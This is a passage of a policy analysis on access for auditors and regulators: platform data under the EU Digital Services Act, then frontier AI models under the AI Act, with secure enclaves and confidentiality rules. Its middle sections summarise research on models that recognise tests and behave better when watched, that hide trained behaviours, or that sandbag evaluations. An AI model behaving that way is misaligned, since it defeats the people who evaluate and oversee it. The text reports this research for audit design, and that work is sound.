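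*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050*, in force since 29 October 2025, sets out how researchers request platforms' internal data. Each platform must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, but the catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data it omits. They could ask for users' viewing histories, advertising prices, or the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different users different versions of a feature.

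| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides on the application and, if it approves, orders access | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| The platform asks the regulator to change the order | 15 days |
| The regulator decides on the change | 15 days |
| The platform asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| The regulator and the platform agree on a mediator and start | 20 working days |
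| Mediation ends | 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, mediation would end nearly eight months after the application, which is a long wait for a doctoral student.

#### The secure environment

The regulator decides how the researchers will access the data. It may let them download the files, or require a "secure processing environment", a computer system in which they can analyse the data without taking it away. Whoever runs the system must give each researcher an individual login, keep records of access and provide enough computing power for the project. The platform may not restrict storage or the use of standard analytical tools in ways that could hinder the research, unless the regulator's order includes those restrictions.

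The platform may run the secure environment itself. This is convenient, since the data never leaves the company, but the company could learn from the access records what its critics are looking for. A regulator dealing with a hostile platform would do better to insist on an outside operator.

#### Objecting on grounds of secrecy

A platform can ask the regulator to change the order if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant weaknesses in its security or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the order's conditions already reduce it.

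Suppose psychologists ask a video app for its A/B tests of autoplay on teenagers, and the company replies that the files reveal how it ranks videos. The regulator could move the work into a secure environment and let the company replace the names of its ranking signals with codes. The psychologists could probably still study how long teenagers keep watching, but they could not study which signals keep them watching without the real names. For that, the regulator might have to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

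CCIA's *DSA Preserving fundamental rights when authorities and researchers access data* (2023), a technology trade association's submission, had asked for strict limits on the type of information researchers could request. The Commission kept a proportionality test, but under its regulation commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get access, not an automatic ground for refusal. This approach is better because much of the data that would explain a platform's effects has commercial value.

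Mediation is between the regulator and the platform, which pays for it, and researchers join only if the regulator invites them. The regulator can decline to take part, and if the talks fail, its decision stands unless a court intervenes. A company therefore gains little from mediation except time, whereas Apple can reject a conciliator's recommendation and leave its refusal in place. Researchers whose application fails are entitled to the regulator's reasons, but the regulation does not offer them mediation.

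The 2025 audits reveal little about how well researcher access works. KPMG counted no negative conclusions on Article 40, but noted that auditors had done limited testing and that investigations were still open. The 2025–26 audits are the first to cover the new procedure, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025, days after the second round of audits came out, the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers' access to public data, and the others concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. X had stopped researchers from collecting public data independently, and its own application process was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital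 Services Act*. X had 90 working days to fix the access breach.

Trade secrets can hardly have been the obstacle, since the posts were already public. A platform can block research as effectively with a slow or confusing application process as with a trade secret claim, which is a good reason for the deadlines in the newer procedure.

The Commission's reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee posted an inconsistently redacted copy and called it a secret censorship decision, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) recount in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* points out that the law required publication anyway.

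### Routine audits and useful records

Albert warns that audits may become "just another routinised compliance product", and there is good evidence for this. According to DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, auditors cleared all eight platforms in a comparison of rules on influencer advertising, even though they seemed to understand the duty differently. X replaced a critical auditor with one whose industry group had advised silence on the disputed points. The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% could equally reflect better compliance or auditors and clients getting used to each other.

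Defenders of the system can reply that regulators do not have to trust an auditor's grade to use its report. The Commission describes audits as one source of information among several. FTI's report gave the Commission a dated list of gaps in X's risk assessment, and X had to explain in writing why it would not fix them, so it would be hard for X to argue later that it had not been told. Auditors also do not always grow more lenient. KPMG found that the share of services failing the duty to tell people promptly about decisions on reported content rose from 15% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

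But a record helps only if the regulator acts on it, and the Commission had still not ruled on X's systemic risks when Albert wrote, a year after FTI's report came out. The Commission has also acted against Temu, a shopping platform that had not published its first audit report by December 2025. The following May, it fined Temu €200 million over the platform's assessment of the risks from illegal products. In October, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix some of the violations, on condition that an independent auditor check the work. That audit should be more useful than an annual audit because the auditor has a specific plan to check and the Commission will rule on the outcome.

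The criticism is therefore strongest for the duties on systemic risk, where auditors lack an outside standard and mostly use the platform's own. The Commission could help by publishing benchmarks, telling auditors to give conclusions during investigations, and requiring its consent before a platform drops an auditor that has criticised it.

It has some time to do this before the first audit of ChatGPT. The audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, around December 2026 for ChatGPT, and the auditor then has a year to finish its report. The 2024 regulation already mentions applications built on large language models, and requires auditors to examine the company's own controls before choosing their tests.

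## How much an AI auditor needs to see, and how it can be shown

The Digital Services Act gives auditors access to all relevant data, but it does not settle what an AI auditor would need. How much access a law should require depends on what auditors can learn from each kind. Requiring developers to open a model's internal workings would be excessive if auditors could learn the same things by querying it, but query access would not be enough if a dangerous model could pass the tests.

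### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, white-box access and a "grey-box" level between them, with a limited view of the model's internals. The table divides these levels by the questions an auditor can answer with them and adds access to the company itself.

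| Access | What the auditor can do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Does the product do harmful things when asked? |
| Queries without filters | Switch off the safety filters, or query a version that the company has not trained to refuse | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on the auditor's own examples | Does the model have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out? |
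| White-box | Read and alter the model's internal activity | Do its internals show signs of deception, or of recognising a test, that its answers do not? |
| Staff, logs and training records | Interview employees, read internal documents, watch decisions being made | Does the company do what it says it does? |

An auditor who can only query the finished model often can't tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. Rare behaviour is also hard to find this way. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an auditor who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it. With grey-box access, the auditor can read the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and so estimate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear.

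An auditor can have white-box access without receiving a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. A company's objection to handing over the weights therefore doesn't apply to letting an auditor study them on the company's own servers.

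Even complete access to a model reveals little about how the company uses it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that evaluators working on site could observe how staff make and escalate decisions and find gaps between written policies and practice that are hard to see remotely. An audit limited to what the developer chooses to show would be "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them", a phrase that *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) quotes from Smith, McKenzie and Jones.

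Auditors also need enough time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could run existing tests in that time, but would have struggled to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

### What access buys in practice

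*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much each extra level of access helps an auditor. It also tests whether an auditor with less access could make up for it with more queries (data) or a more powerful method of analysis (compute).

They simulated the auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained on examples with known answers. They tested many combinations of access, data and compute, running each 64 times. A probe with the least access received only the model's answer. The next level added the model's numerical confidence in that answer. Further levels gave access to the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. When two combinations scored equally well, the researchers could work out how much data or compute would replace a given amount of access.

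| | Measuring unfairness | Catching a swapped answer | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do a model's predictions differ, on average, between two groups? | Is this answer genuine, or did the model give it to another input? | Did the model lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
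| What helped most | More data and compute | More access | Access to one hidden layer |

More access did little to improve estimates of unfairness, such as the gap of 0.10 when a model approves 60% of loan applicants from one group and 50% from another. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error in estimating such gaps by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

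With swapped answers, however, an auditor who saw only the model's answers did about as well as guessing, no matter how much data or compute it had. The researchers scored the probes by how often they rated a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On average, access to the model's confidence added 0.08 to the score, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Full access therefore brought the average to only about 0.69. This matters to a legislator worried about companies cheating, because extra queries don't help if the company can falsify the replies.

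In the lie-detection task, data could partly replace access. The scores use the same scale.

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than an auditor with no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Once the auditor had the layer nearest the output, each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor with only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's model was also the only one for which enough transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

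These probes were trained on models instructed to deceive, and were much worse at recognising lies that arose in other ways, such as a model denying that it knew something. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on such lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more transcripts often lowered scores on these lies slightly, probably because the probes were learning the peculiarities of one kind of lie.

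The study's exact figures should not go into a statute, because the classifiers were tiny and a real auditor will seldom have thousands of replies labelled as honest or dishonest. Many of the paper's charts also show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt could not count on. But the study makes a good case against requiring the same access for every audit. Its lie-detection probes used a compressed summary of each hidden layer, so a possible compromise is for a company to share only those summaries, which might give an auditor most of the benefit while revealing only a small part of the model's internals.

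### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, thinks auditors need much more access. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which it wrote with AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, argues that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result. A deceptive model could then pass its tests and misbehave once customers were using it.

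Apollo and OpenAI tested this on OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Written reasoning may not show all of a model's awareness that it might be in a test. Anthropic found signs of this awareness at a rate of 6.5% in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning.

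Apollo Research therefore wants outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, the model's raw reasoning, its internal activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. It also proposes giving them whatever access the company's own evaluators had, unless the company can show that this is unnecessary. This rule would keep up with the technology without a new statute, and the company would already have built the tools. But a company could avoid giving outsiders white-box access by not running white-box tests itself.

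There is good evidence that white-box access is less useful than Apollo suggests, at least with current methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 versions of an open model hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each version and made ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with its best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote varied passages for the target to continue. No white-box tool did as well, and one meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%.

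That result does not refute Apollo's argument. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to keep a secret rather than to behave well during tests. They also found that their agent, which ran on the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good evidence from its tools, so a more capable investigator might get more from them. The best black-box tools also required control over the prompt format, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. Apollo's own experiment on o3 required editing the model's reasoning, which takes more access than a customer gets but less than full white-box access.

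Fine-tuning may be the more valuable addition. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team secretly trained some of five models to underperform on tests, and another team tried to identify them. Using queries and internal probes, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it classified only two correctly, but training on a single correct example restored full performance in every model that had been underperforming. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, which caused false alarms. Fine-tuning was therefore more useful for showing what a model could do than for proving that it had been trained to underperform. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous mostly needs to know what it can do.

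#### Leaks and cost

Deeper access also gives an auditor more to leak. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone can work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and even an honest one may carry know-how to another company. Supervising evaluators takes up employees' time, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

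They conclude that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, access logs and confidentiality agreements. This is convincing for model weights, which can stay on the company's servers, and for unauthorised use, which logs can reveal. It is less convincing for know-how, because an evaluator can't unlearn it, and this is a reason to be more careful with training records than with tests of the model, even though the weights are worth more.

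### Four levels of assurance

An auditor's conclusion means little unless readers know how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this.

| Level | Duration | Information required | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; written reasoning and output scores; company statements; interviews with key staff | Abilities that are hard to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
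| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampered hardware |
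| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Completely new methods of evasion |

An AAL-1 auditor could report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Neither could rule out that the company had trained another model in secret.

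Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. They estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year.

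Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, so they would benefit from a large market for audits. The framework is still useful, mainly because it separates mistakes from deception. Samples and interviews may be enough if a legislature wants to catch careless companies, but to catch dishonest ones it needs to give auditors a right to look beyond what the company offers to show them. Confidentiality agreements alone will not make companies comfortable with that.

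### Showing information without handing it over

Auditors have secrets too, including their test questions. If a company sees these, they may end up in its training data, and the next model will score well without being any safer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests from details such as the position of the steering wheel. They call it a "mutual privacy problem" when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. For example, the auditor may need the model's internals, while the company wants to monitor the auditor to check that it stays within the agreed limits.

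An audit may find less if the auditor keeps its methods private. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, after an early outside audit, that it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their methods. They answer that companies could instead give evaluators more information, and that independence is worth some duplicated work. That seems to justify keeping the test questions private, but an auditor loses little by discussing its general approach.

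**On-site reading rooms** suit documents, logs and interviews. The auditor reads the material on the company's premises or on a monitored device, and may take notes but not copies. Companies use similar "clean rooms" in mergers, where a buyer's representatives may study a rival's secrets but must stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. METR's researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in 2026 to investigate how its agents had hacked another company. The company can see which files the auditor opens, as a platform can when it runs its own secure environment.

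**Company-run tests** leave the model with the company. The auditor sends prompts or instructions, and the company runs them and returns the results. This is the cheapest and most common method, but the company can see the test and may be able to substitute a different model or a better answer. Some developers promise not to keep the prompts, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. A neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets could solve the problem, if the two sides could find one they both trusted.

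**Cryptographic proofs** could prevent some kinds of cheating. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can show that it ran a calculation correctly on a particular model without revealing the model. A proof that an answer came from the right model and the right prompt would directly address the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues found so hard to detect. But the proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed let the company see the whole audit, and the methods are not yet efficient enough to use reliably on very large models. Multiparty computation, a related technique, lets two sides calculate a result together without showing each other their data. *TRUCE* (2024), an open-source platform for private tests, offers this as one of five options. The others are using an enclave, or trusting the model's owner, the test's owner or a third party.

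### A secure enclave, step by step

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner should not be able to read it. The chip also signs a "hash", a short code that identifies the software running inside, so outsiders can check that nobody has changed the program.

In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute tested the method using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the test took 28 minutes. The computation took little more than one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

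Google used real secrets in 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark that covers subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The procedure has seven steps:

1. The company prepares its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code.
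2. One of them starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special power. In this case the enclave was on Google's own cloud.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash and checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
4. If necessary, they exchange a mock model and mock prompts, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection.
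6. Each side reviews the other's code, with secret passages redacted. A program is supposed to check that the redacted passages use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
7. When both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them.

| | What it learns | What it should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Google | That the test took place, what subjects it covered, and any of AVERI's code that is open to review | The prompts and Gemini's responses |
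| AVERI | Gemini's responses, which its staff graded, and any of Google's code that is open to review | The model's weights and Google's proprietary code |

In Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind says simply that Google cannot see the prompts. The technical paper gives AVERI less assurance than that. Any user of an enclave has to trust the chip makers, here Intel and Nvidia, to have kept their secret keys safe and to have written sound low-level software. AVERI also had to trust Google in three ways:

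- Google's services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.
- Outsiders could read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they could not rebuild it and get an identical copy to compare.
- Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and rewriting it for the check in step 6 would have taken too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip maker conspire. That assurance is weaker when the cloud provider is also the company under test. The 2024 trial was better because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, which neither Anthropic nor the institute owned. A later test could run a real model on a third company's cloud and have someone independent verify the report. The evaluator would also want proof that the model in the enclave is the one customers use, which the seven steps do not provide.

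Enclaves can also have ordinary bugs. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws in an enclave system that Meta built to process private messages. Meta fixed them before launch, but only because it had let outside experts examine the system.

The Google trial involved only prompts and responses, but enclaves can also support white-box tests. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, reports that the Brussels think tank Pour Demain used one to study the internal activity of GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The work ran 33% to 38% slower than without the enclave and the analysis tools, and most of the delay came from the tools. An audit can tolerate that delay, so speed is no longer a strong reason to refuse such tests. Companies and evaluators still need to review code and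 settle legal terms, which Trask and colleagues consider the main bottleneck.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds broad academic agreement that secure systems can allow deeper access, but also finds that companies have put in place less than is possible. A law could narrow that gap by requiring a company that refuses access on grounds of secrecy to offer a secure alternative, as the Digital Services Act requires of platforms that object to a researcher's request. The alternative could be an enclave for tests of a model, but the auditor would still have to go to the company for staff interviews and internal records.

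## The EU AI Act: regulators' access to models and the duty of confidentiality

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to the most capable AI models under the AI Act, an EU regulation of 2024. Before then, it could examine them only if their developers agreed. In May, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act's strictest rules for developers apply to the most advanced general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

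### From a request for documents to an evaluation

The Commission normally starts by requesting information in writing. Under the official text on its *Article 91* page, it can ask a developer for the technical documentation that the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Developers that do not answer also risk a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

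The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for the next step, evaluating the model itself. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents it obtained are insufficient. It may also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. The second ground does not require a failed request for documents, so a company cannot delay an evaluation indefinitely by responding to requests. In both cases, the Commission can demand access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software query the model) or other technical means, including the source code.

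An evaluator would learn little from source code alone, because a model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lists what else the Commission may ask for, including the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. Access can extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". This resembles Apollo Research's proposal that outsiders should get whatever access the company's own evaluators had. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would need a reason to ask for weights when queries would be enough.

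The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logs of what the evaluators do, which keeps the test questions private. But a company also relies on such logs to notice when an evaluator copies something improperly, so the Commission ought to keep its own.

Neither article mentions interviews with staff, nor do the 2026 rules. The technical committee in the Google case, by contrast, can question employees and inspect premises. The AI Office can ask for written explanations and internal records, but a company's lawyers will probably draft the explanations.

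#### Outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model for it. It can find them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or pick them directly from the scientific panel. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contract with the developer or another AI company over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would have excluded many of the people who know most about testing frontier models, because they learned it under contract with the companies that make them.

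The developer can object that an expert lacks the necessary expertise or independence, but it has no veto. A platform has more influence under the Digital Services Act because it hires its own auditor.

#### Fines and emergency orders

A developer that breaks the rules or refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. It can, for example, keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law.

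### What officials and experts must keep secret

Articles 91 and 92 contain no exception for trade secrets. The Act instead protects secrets by binding the people who receive them. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code, as well as security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. Authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary, and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it.

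Article 78 does not protect secrets in the cases where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive excuses disclosure, such as journalism or exposing wrongdoing in the public interest. The Commission and national authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. They may also share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU if they have an arrangement with it that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Britain's AI Security Institute might not qualify, because it tests models but does not regulate them. That would be a loss, because by May 2026 the institute had tested Mythos and no EU authority had.

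The 2026 rules extend these duties to the outside experts, who must also maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to maintain them. The rules do not stop an expert from joining a competing AI company the day after the appointment ends, whereas members of Google's technical committee have to wait a year. The expert would still owe a duty of secrecy, but that does little to keep know-how from spreading.

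The Commission's own security also matters. In May, a Commission spokesperson gave no details when asked how it would protect any access it received. The 2026 rules require the Commission to check an expert's security but set no technical standard for handling model weights, though the weights can usually stay on the developer's servers.

#### Access to the Commission's file

If the Commission is considering a fine, the developer has a right to see the evidence, which may include other people's secrets. Suppose an AI agent hacks a hospital, and the hospital gives the Commission a full account of the weaknesses in its network. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings with a redacted copy of the account. A few named lawyers and technical experts from outside the company may read the whole file, but may not share its contents with the developer. The developer then has at least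 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

Judge Mehta refused Google something similar, but Google had already lost its case, unlike a developer at this stage. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can still withhold a document if the likely harm to whoever supplied it outweighs the document's value to the defence.

The Commission can require anyone who claims secrecy to justify the claim for each document and describe every redaction. If they do not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If it rejects a claim, the supplier of the information has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but must allow at least another week before the information is disclosed, which gives the supplier a little time to go to court.

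### What the Code of Practice asks for

The Commission cannot evaluate every model itself, so much of the outside testing depends on a voluntary code. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models can show that they meet their safety duties, though following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

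Signatories promise to involve outside evaluators twice, before they release a model and while it is on the market.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Whatever the tests need, including, "as appropriate", internal activity, written reasoning and a version with few safeguards | The most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, all free of charge |
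| Other support | Relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and enough time | Published criteria for choosing evaluators |
| Company's use of the test records | No storing or analysing them without permission | Only to assess and reduce risk; no training on them without permission |
| Exceptions | The model is "similarly safe or safer"; or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator | The model is "similarly safe or safer" |

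The company has a lot of discretion over what counts as "appropriate". The Code defines the word as suitable and necessary for assessing systemic risk, but the company makes the first judgement. An evaluator who disagrees has no right to appeal, but can complain to the AI Office, which could then ask the company to explain its decision.

#### When a company may do without evaluators

A new model counts as similarly safe to an earlier model whose risks were acceptable if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor increases that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also know of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make the new model more dangerous.

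A company could hardly use this exception for a new flagship model, because it would normally be advertising the model's higher scores. A series of small updates is more worrying, because the Code does not clearly stop a company from comparing each version with the one before it, and ten minor increases could add up to a major one.

The other exception applies if the company searches early and still cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To qualify, evaluators need expertise, good security and, if they will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. A company could abuse the confidentiality condition by offering an agreement so broad that no independent evaluator would sign it. But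 it would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which could ask to see the agreement.

#### What reaches the AI Office and the public

A signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted report on a model's risks by the time it releases the model, unless national security law requires redactions. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The report describes the access outside evaluators had and includes any reports they wrote, subject to existing duties of confidentiality. It also contains at least five randomly chosen samples of what the model did in each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for many more. A signatory has therefore agreed in advance to hand over some of the transcripts it might otherwise defend as trade secrets.

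The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the summary leaves out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the safeguards. Evaluators who test a released model may publish their own findings. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, and it may not retaliate by suing evaluators or cutting off their access if they followed rules such as not disrupting the service.

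### Who decides whether secrecy defeats access

The Court of Justice considered a company's right to withhold its methods in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that the customer could not afford it. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, how it reached that result. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

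The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The court ruled that a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance like this, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

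An outside AI evaluator could not simply rely on this ruling. The customer had a legal right to an explanation of a decision about them, backed by the fundamental right to data protection. An evaluator testing whether a model can help build a weapon has no comparable right and may not need any personal data. An explanation would also be of limited use to an evaluator, who has to test the model to check the company's claims about it.

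The ruling also restrains national governments more than EU lawmakers. Austria's exclusion failed because it conflicted with the GDPR. If the EU wrote a strict exception for trade secrets into a future law on AI audits, *Dun & Bradstreet* alone would not override it.

The procedure carries over much better than the right. An authority bound by secrecy can safely read a disputed file, and it has less reason than the company to exaggerate the danger of disclosing it. A future statute could let an evaluator refer a company's refusal to the AI Office and require the company to send the office whatever it had withheld. That step is unnecessary when the AI Office itself requests the information, because Articles 91 and 92 do not let a company refuse on grounds of secrecy.

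### Source code in trade agreements

A developer might also object to disclosure under trade law. Several trade agreements bar governments from demanding the source code of foreign software. The main purpose of these rules is to prevent a country from making foreign companies hand over their technology as a condition of entering its market.

The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, bars a government from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of importing, selling or using the software. A regulator or court may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The trade agreement between the EU and the United Kingdom has a similar ban, with exceptions for demands by courts and competition authorities, and by regulators protecting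 the public safety of people online. General exceptions for matters such as public security also apply.

Whether a private auditor falls within these exceptions depends on whom it works for. An expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92 acts on the Commission's behalf, so the demand still comes from a regulator. An evaluator under the Code of Practice does not need an exception, because the developer has chosen to give it access. A law that made developers open their source code to a private auditor every year would be harder to fit within the USMCA exception, which covers code made available to "the regulatory body" for a specific investigation. A legislature could reduce the risk of falling outside the exception by having the regulator order the access and receive the results.

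The clauses probably matter less for AI than they first appear to, because they protect source code and model weights are not written as code. Test transcripts, safety records and interviews fit the wording even less. The USMCA's reference to algorithms might help a developer withhold its training methods.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

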